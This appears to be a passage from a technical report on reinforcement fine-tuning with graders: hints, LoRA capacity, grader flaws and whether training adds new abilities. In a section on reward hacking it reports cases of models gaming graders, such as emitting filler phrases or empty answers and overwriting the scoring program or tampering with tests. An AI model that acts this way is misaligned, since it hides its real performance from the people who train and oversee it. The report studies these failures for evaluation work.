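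Too much SFT can make the groups uniform again, because a model that has memorized the examples gives nearly the same answer every time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that 85 percent of groups carried no signal at the worst point of one such run. Qu and colleagues found that stopping SFT early didn't solve the problem, because the model then failed to reason reliably in its own style or in the examples' style.

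Their alternative is to use worked solutions as hints. They give the model just enough of the opening of a human-written solution for it to succeed at least once, and let it continue. Half of the training prompts include the hint, and what the model learns with hints carries over to the problems without them. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length of the hint during training to keep the success rate near 50 percent, and then withdraws it. With the same training compute, this method gave 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on new problems for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek's R1, rather than a human, wrote the solutions in that experiment.

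A success rate of zero is therefore a real obstacle only for a customer who has just a simple grader. A customer who can write a more detailed grader, or get a few dozen solutions from an expert or a stronger model, has a reasonable chance of getting past it. The limit is thus less reassuring to a developer than OpenAI's warning suggests, at least for tasks that someone else can already do. If nobody can do the task, the customer has no worked solutions and must rely on partial credit, easier tasks or luck.

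### Tasks with many steps

When a model uses tools, a rollout contains both the model's writing and the tools' output. The model writes a command, such as a search query or a line of code. Software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model can see, and the model continues from there until it finishes or reaches a limit. The grader can then score the final result, for instance by checking whether a program passes its tests. Training normally adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, not those in the tools' output.

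The GRPO formula stays the same, but the score now has to cover many more decisions. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, for example, gives one score to a whole sequence of reasoning and tool use. If a rollout of 50 actions succeeds, all 50 get equal credit, including any that were useless. The software also has to start every rollout in a group from the same conditions, such as a fresh copy of the files, so that their scores can be compared fairly.

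Long tasks also produce more uniform groups. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task only 12 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, that falls to 1.2 percent, and a group of eight rollouts would usually contain no successes. Small improvements per step are therefore valuable, since going from 80 to 90 percent makes the model about ten times as likely to finish.

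*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to start from a partly completed task, sample several versions of the model's next step, and score each one. The software can then assign credit to a specific step, but the customer needs records of partly completed tasks and a way to score a single step. In some groups, every sample still gets the same score.

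These remedies don't always work for small models. Verma tried to train a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in whole software repositories. After several rounds of changes, the training was stable but the model still wasn't learning. Verma then switched to having a stronger model guide it.

### What LoRA can carry

Many services train only a LoRA adapter, so it matters whether this small set of added weights can store everything RFT teaches. The adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, scaled by a constant $\gamma$, to each original weight matrix $W$, giving $W+\gamma BA$. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, determines how many weights the training can change.

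Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA adapters of different ranks with full training, which updates all of a model's weights. In reinforcement learning on two sets of math problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did as well with a rank of one, the lowest possible, as with full training. A larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems also showed almost no difference between the two methods.

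This is because a grader provides very little information. A right-or-wrong score is at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or about 320,000 bits, while the rank-one adapter had about 3 million parameters. By the same count, R1-Zero's entire training provided about 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce it. In SFT, every token of an example answer carries information, so with enough examples a small adapter runs out of capacity and learns more slowly than the full model would. LoRA therefore works well for reinforcing successful uses of a model's existing knowledge, but poorly for teaching it a large body of new facts.

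The bit count limits how much information the model can get from the grader, but not how much the model can improve. A few thousand bits might be enough to identify which of several familiar approaches works on a task, and that could raise the success rate substantially.

In the Thinking Machines experiments, adapters on only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, did clearly worse than adapters that included the other large layers. *Structure Over Scale* reports that under GRPO with moderate batch sizes, raising the rank beyond a certain point caused sudden, permanent failures. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at ranks up to 512 in SFT, and its reinforcement learning runs worked at every rank it reports, so these failures probably depend on other settings such as batch size and learning rate. Neither result suggests that a small adapter is too weak for RFT.

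A provider that offers only LoRA therefore saves money but probably does little to limit what customers can achieve with a grader, at least on tasks like these math problems. LoRA also makes the results easier to share. At 16 bits per parameter, the rank-one adapter for the Llama model would take up about six megabytes, and anyone who already had the model could add it without repeating the training.

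## What graders measure and how models exploit them

RFT makes high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. How much a model actually improves therefore depends on how well the grader distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

### Types of grader

Microsoft's guide lists six types of grader. The table shows each one applied to the law firm's task of categorizing contract clauses. OpenAI's platform offered every type except the remote endpoint.

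| Grader | How it scores an answer | What could fool it |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Compares the answer with a reference and gives 1 or 0 | If the answer only has to contain the right category, a list of all 41 |
| Text similarity | Measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference | A wrong answer that reuses the reference's words |
| Code | Runs the customer's Python program on the answer | Anything the program doesn't test for |
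| Model | Asks a second language model for a number, following written instructions | A confident explanation of the wrong category |
| Remote endpoint | Sends the answer to the customer's server, which returns a score | Depends on what the server checks |
| Weighted combination | Puts several scores into a formula | An answer that does well only on the easiest part |

Similarity scores can be misleading even when no model is exploiting them. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial, o4-mini reads medical case descriptions and answers a question about each in a single phrase. A fuzzy text match counts for 85 percent of the score and an exact match for 15 percent. Before training, the model averaged about 0.57 on 100 cases, but in one run only 16 answers matched the reference exactly. Some of the others were also right, such as "gallstone ileus",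 which lost almost a fifth of the marks because the reference spelled it "gall stone ileus". But "hypopituitarism", a hormone deficiency, scored 0.48 when the correct answer was "pituitary adenoma", a tumor. If every answer in a group is wrong, training with this grader favors the one whose spelling is closest to the right answer.

Code graders are more precise, within the platform's limits. Microsoft allows two minutes and two gigabytes, which is enough to run a short program on some test inputs or check the solution to an equation, but not to build a large software project. Without a network connection, the code also can't query a live database or another model. OpenAI's *Graders* lists almost the same limits, with two processor cores instead of one. *openai now has an rl api which is broadly accessible*, an outside user's account, says the service handled only single-turn tasks but describes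 the graders as "pretty general in practice". None of these limits apply to a grader on the customer's own computer.

In OpenAI's security-policy example, one grader scores the verdict and another scores the explanation, and each score counts for half of the total. The explanation grader is a model that receives the whole policy, a reference explanation, a five-level scale and the explanation to be graded. It doesn't receive the verdict, so it can't check whether the explanation supports it. A correct verdict with a worthless explanation earns 0.5, as does a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation. Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them would give both answers zero. Neither grader can check whether the company follows its policy.

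### Outcomes, steps and rubrics

An outcome grader gives one score to the finished attempt, while a step grader scores each stage of the work. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), outcome scores cause useless steps to share the credit with useful ones.

An outcome grader also rewards right answers that the model reached by bad reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It guesses right on another 22.5 percent, so more than two-thirds of its rewarded answers are guesses. OpenAI suggests turning such questions into open-ended ones. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that this discards the wrong options, which are useful because people designed them to be tempting. It recommends designing better wrong options.

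Scoring each step would address both problems if the step scores were reliable, but they usually come from another model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In one, 43 percent of the improvement in a step grader's scores disappeared when the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, so much of what the model had learned was a writing style. In another, a small model trained on such scores fell from 71 to 31 percent on grade-school math problems. A program can score steps exactly when a task follows written rules that the program can apply. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) builds such a test, in which training on outcomes alone ran out of useful signal within a few training steps.

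For open-ended work such as medical advice, customers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader model checks one by one. Rubric graders are usually less reliable than tests because their results depend on how an answer reads, while a test checks what the answer does and normally gives the same result every time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused in 10 percent of its judgments on medical answers and 20 percent on science answers. For gpt-oss-120b, a stronger and more expensive grader, the figures were about 5 and 6 percent. Both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted text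 on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

Tests can misgrade code too. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair problems. Rule-based math graders almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7 and 14 percent of correct ones, often because of notation.

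### How errors affect training

Suppose a model solves a task on 2 percent of its attempts, and the grader passes all of these but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong. The grader rewards the 20 correct attempts and 49 wrong ones, so only 29 percent of the rewarded attempts are correct. For a success rate $p$ and a false-positive rate $f$ (the share of wrong attempts that pass), the share is

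$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The table gives the share of rewarded attempts that are correct.

| True success rate | Grader passes 1% of wrong attempts | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

The same grader can be adequate when a model often succeeds at a task and very poor when a customer is trying to bring out an ability the model rarely shows.

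Even so, training can work when most rewarded attempts are wrong. In the example, every correct attempt earns a reward but only one wrong attempt in 20 does, so correct attempts still do better on average. Gupta and Joshi describe the strength of this signal as

$$J=1-f-m$$

where $m$ is the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects. Here $J$ is 0.95, so random errors weaken the average signal by only 5 percent, leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At zero the scores carry no information, and below zero training makes the model worse.

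Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the review, researchers inverted the scores on 40 percent of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, compared with 76 percent with accurate scores. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they inverted 30 percent, so the formula is incomplete. False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same value of $J$.

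Grader errors are much more dangerous when a model can learn to cause them. If the 49 wrong attempts in the example all passed because of the same trick, the trick would work every time the model used it and would earn more than twice as many rewards as genuine solutions. Training would then probably make the trick common before the model got much better at the task.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered an accurate grader so that it also passed any answer containing a chosen word. With the accurate grader, the model got 86 percent of the sums right after training. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it, and accuracy leveled off at 64 percent because nearly every answer now earned full marks, which left little to learn from. When the word was "python",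 accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model started writing Python code that was never run and making up the output.

Such a collapse can happen even if the starting model rarely uses the word. Checking a grader on the starting model's answers is therefore not enough, because training may produce answers that the sample didn't contain. Rejecting correct answers did less harm in these experiments. For instance, when the grader rejected correct answers written in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

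### Measured cases of reward hacking

Unlike the keyword experiments, which planted a flaw on purpose, Mahmoud and colleagues used ordinary graders and looked for flaws that the model found by itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b grading its answers against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrongly earned credit.

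The stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. The grader mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric rewarded the wrong thing. About 90 percent of its weight was for including particular content, and only 9 percent was for avoiding mistakes or other faults.

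Other models have found ways to pass without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 percent of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the grader model tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. In another experiment, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which caused the grader model to pass them wrongly. Adding a check on style stopped this. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case with GPT-4o as the grader, which the researchers never saw again after they switched to a simpler grader.

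Some of the worst results come from tasks where the model can change the grader. In one coding experiment in the review, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that scored its work. By the end, it overwrote the program in 99.9 percent of attempts and solved only 1.2 percent of the problems. In a similar experiment, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then used SFT to train six models on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained the cheat. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A customer who uses a stronger model's solutions to get RFT started should therefore check them for cheating.

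Models don't always exploit flawed tests. In one study, incomplete tests for short Python programs inflated the training score by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps, presumably because the flaws had no common pattern for the model to learn.

### Signs and remedies

The classic sign of reward hacking is a training score that keeps rising while performance on a separate test stalls or falls. Microsoft's guide tells customers to suspect reward hacking if the average scores on the training and validation prompts diverge. This comparison catches tricks that work only on the training prompts, but the same grader scores both sets, so a trick that works on any prompt raises both averages. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising on prompts the model had not trained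 on, even after the panel's scores had leveled off.

OpenAI's platform kept the three checkpoints with the highest validation scores. If a model had learned a trick for raising its scores that also worked on the validation examples, these could easily have been the checkpoints that used it most. Customers therefore need a second measure not used in training. OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to read the model's outputs throughout training and check whether quality falls as scores rise.

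Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a customer could use it to decide when to stop training.

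To prevent hacking, Microsoft recommends using code or string checks wherever possible and giving explicit credit for essential steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. Both companies also encourage partial credit, although the medical tutorial's spelling scores show that it can reward wrong answers.

Flaws can be cheap to repair once someone has found them. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process fixed nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In the experiment with empty answers, training the grader to reject the tricks researchers had found prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. But a new search still found short strings that got wrong answers past the improved graders 9 to 31 percent of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense against learnable tricks during actual training. Most training experiments used Qwen models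 with at most 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may be better at finding tricks.

Reward hacking usually means a customer gains less real ability than the training score suggests. But it also weakens the evidence when a developer trains its own model against a grader and finds little improvement. If the model was exploiting the grader, a customer with a better grader might succeed.

### Gains from random scores

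Some models improve even when the scores used to train them carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the accurate grader with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
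| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of attempts, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Their explanation is that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 61 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Training with the uninformative graders raised the share with code to about 90 percent or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same habit ruined the models in the keyword experiment, where the grader rewarded it whether or not the answer was right.

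Random scores should raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping upsets this balance, because its tighter limit on rare tokens strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, which depend more on how strong the model already is.

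Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed 55 percent of the problems correctly from memory. Llama 3.1 8B completed 4 percent. On new problems that the Qwen model could not have memorized, only accurate scores produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Shao and colleagues found that the inaccurate graders changed the model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended.

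The effect extends beyond Qwen, although Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit for most Llama and OLMo models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same attempts with the same random scores. With one set of attempts, the first version gained 2.9 points on average and the second 13.7. Since everything else was identical, the difference must come from what each version could already do.

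A large gain on an old math test is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the grader, especially if it is a Qwen model. A second run with random scores would show how much of the gain depends on the grader. The starting model's score also has to be measured fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several well-known papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated the models' scores before training. They say RFT should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could noticeably raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score.

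## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Even random scores can bring out habits a model already has, so researchers disagree about how much more an accurate grader can do. Some think RFT only makes a model more likely to find answers it could already find with enough attempts. Others think a model can learn to solve problems the starting model could not, if training runs longer, teaches it to combine simple skills, or moves gradually from easier to harder problems.

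If RFT only makes existing abilities reliable, a developer making an inability argument could let the starting model try each dangerous task a few hundred times and treat any task it never solved as out of reach for RFT too. If RFT can also add abilities, the model could learn to do a dangerous task after training even though every one of those attempts failed.

### Evidence that the starting model catches up

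*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and image-based problems. The models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given more attempts, up to 1,024 on some tests. On the Minerva test, for example, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

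They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 Olympiad-level math problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
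| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by three points. On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and after that pass@256 fell by more than pass@1 rose.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem on 20 percent of attempts and another on 2 percent, and training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 percent. Average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

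The starting models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of the same 23. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that those answers were similar to ones it already tended to give. They checked this on only two problems, so it is the weakest part of their case.

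In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The features that training strengthened most had to do with layout, such as step breaks and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers strengthened those features directly in the starting model, without training it, its score rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5 percent. The score counted only answers in the required format, so much of the early gain came from writing answers the grader could read. Longer training did improve the model's math, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0 to 40.8 percent over another 2,000 steps.

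In a second experiment, Du and colleagues collected 29 grade-school math problems for which a similar model's default answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But 23.5 percent of its individual attempts were correct, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond the abilities it started with. ProRL, a 2025 project, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with GRPO for an unusually long time. The researchers periodically reset the reference model so that the drift penalty did not hold the trained model near its starting point. They concluded that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025),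 which describes prolonged training of the same starting model, reports gains of 54.8 percent on logic puzzles but only 14.7 percent in math. A model may have more to gain on tasks that its earlier training covered less well.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four ProRL authors, retested the ProRL models. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each math question and between 1,024 and 16,384 at the others. Out of about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, 39 of them outside math, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance explains some of these differences, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts could easily miss it if tested again, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

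ProRL mostly improved reliability. On a hard version of graph coloring, where connected points must have different colors, it raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but both the base model and the ProRL model solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 percent with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 30 percent and the base model scored 40 percent. On three other puzzle tasks, however, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

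The 48 gains matter more for safety than the 175 losses, although Wu and colleagues emphasize that losses outnumber gains. A customer who trains a model usually still has the starting model and can use whichever one works, so the losses matter little to that customer. A new dangerous ability also remains a concern for the developer even if the model has become worse at an unrelated task, such as counting legs.

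### Combining simple skills

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability just by getting better at each step. They invented four kinds of puzzle that models could not have memorized, including one in which the model combines the settings of a simplified Enigma machine. They trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 steps, using only puzzles with a single operation, and then tested them on puzzles with two to five. Of the puzzles that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 percent at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on those puzzles. Some of the Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had already mastered.

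The explanation is the same arithmetic that makes long tasks hard to train on. Raising a model's accuracy from 30 to 70 percent per step raises its chance of completing five steps from 0.24 percent to 17 percent.

Both sides could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the model can do the puzzle. A model with a 0.24 percent success rate has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would probably say it cannot do the puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so Yue and colleagues would probably say it can. The disagreement stops mattering for longer tasks, where successes can be too rare to find by sampling. At 20 steps, the model with 30 percent accuracy per step would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts. With 95 percent accuracy per step, it would succeed 36 percent of the time.

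In these puzzles, the model only has to carry out the steps one after another. Results conflict on tasks that require it to work out how two skills fit together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, conclude that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had learned two math skills separately mostly failed at problems that needed both. They also scored near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

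Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities seems to depend on whether the model gets some practice at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen supervised fine-tuning examples of two-part problems could solve problems with three to five parts after reinforcement learning. A model without those examples did not improve, although it had all the separate skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that adding two-part problems to the training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58 to 78 percent.

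Training doesn't have to cover every combination of skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures stayed difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on whole multi-step tasks because this also improves the separate skills, while training on the skills alone may not be enough. A customer who can grade only the separate parts of a task may therefore gain much less than one who can grade the finished result.

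Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the best evidence that a model can build a method it did not have before. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, so they knew exactly what it had learned. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take too many tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts that applied several rules in one step. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After training, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. The grader checked only the format and the final letter, but most of the shortcuts the model learned were valid.

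A second version of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that it had never needed in training, and used it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

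These tasks were artificial, and the starting model failed at them because of the length limit. With a higher limit, it could presumably have solved many of them one step at a time. Training also relied on skills the model already had. When the small model's earlier training contained few chains of simplifying steps, it never reliably learned the shortcuts. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can only make complete solutions more frequent, because the starting model produced no complete solutions to the hardest problems.

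### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum that alternates a few worked solutions with GRPO, and it also enabled models to solve problems they had failed before. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others they had solved before.

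The gains came from both reinforcement learning and training on a teacher's solutions. Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. A reasoning model from DeepSeek got only 15 percent of MATH-500 right on the first attempt, compared with 50 percent for an older Qwen model without special training in reasoning. If the test settings lowered the reasoning model's score, for instance by cutting off long answers, it may have solved some of the new problems only because it had adapted to those settings. For a customer, though, it makes little difference which part of the training produced the gains.

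### Which choices account for the gain

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base and trained models' choices one token at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on math problems and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

The researchers then ran both models together. At every position, software compared each model's most likely token. If the two tokens matched, the starting model wrote the next token as usual. If they differed, which happened at about 4 percent of positions, the software used the trained model's token. This hybrid had a pass@1 of 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training. In the same test on MATH-500, with three pairs of models, the hybrids recovered between 87 and 107 percent of the gain.

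Part of the hybrid's gain came from a single word. The hybrid began every answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, and making the starting model begin that way was enough alone to raise its pass@1 to 13.2 percent. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Most of that later gain depended on the trained model's particular choices, since the starting model reached only 14.7 percent when it used its own most likely token at the points of disagreement. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few were signs of reflection such as "Wait". Simple rules that forced the starting model to write "Wait" or begin a word with "Re" at certain points reduced pass@1 to between 2 and 5 percent.

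The experiment shows that the starting model can write most of a good solution if something else makes a small share of the decisions. This fits the view that RFT brings out existing abilities, but it doesn't show that the starting model could have made those decisions itself. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on two moves out of 50 might win a game they would otherwise have lost. In the hybrid's average answer, the 4 percent share amounts to about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything written after it. The hybrid's answers were also nearly twice as long as the starting model's. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that training creates lines of reasoning the starting model lacked.

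They also made a separate run with many more attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model did about as well in one attempt as the starting model did in four, but its lead disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid did better than the trained model at 256 attempts, probably because it kept more of the starting model's variety, but its lead over the starting model could be due to chance. The trained model's score at 256 attempts therefore seems to understate how useful its choices are. Anyone with the weights of both models can combine them, though they have to run both.

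### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, while customers can now train models with a trillion. Most of the tasks were math problems, with some programming and puzzles. Few experiments included long tasks with tools, such as testing a computer network for weaknesses. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might let models learn something new.

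RFT customers also usually begin with a finished model, whereas the math experiments of Yue and colleagues and the study by Zhang and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained. A finished model can already lay out an answer properly, so it has less to gain from learning the format. It can still improve substantially overall, as ProRL's results on graph coloring show.

Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on the number of attempts. After 128 straight failures, a success rate of 2.3 percent is still possible. That limit falls to 0.3 percent after 1,024 failures and 0.04 percent after 8,192. As Wu and colleagues point out, a model normally gives every possible answer some tiny probability. With unlimited attempts, no solution would count as new. The comparison is informative only if the number of attempts is practical to make and check.

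With many attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of finding the right one within 256 guesses and a 64 percent chance within 1,024. Models don't guess at random, but the starting model benefits more from luck because its answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the starting model averaged 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, and the trained model averaged 8.0. This difference in luck could exaggerate how far starting models catch up with trained ones.

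Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers to the hardest problems were lucky by reading the reasoning behind them. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME problems. It also caught up with the trained model on programming tests, which a model can hardly pass by luck. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although these samples are small. Lucky answers are a greater risk at the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues allowed, and they acknowledge that even rare grading mistakes could affect results at that scale.

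Yue and colleagues are probably right about relatively short training runs on math and programming, where other groups have repeatedly found the same pattern. Their claim is too strong as a general limit on RFT. Long training added a small number of abilities, mainly on puzzles, and Abdulsalam and colleagues watched a new method develop step by step. A developer can use the starting model's pass@256 as a rough guide to what a customer might achieve with RFT, but not as an upper limit.

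### Why reliability is a gain in capability

Suppose a model solves a task once in 100 attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

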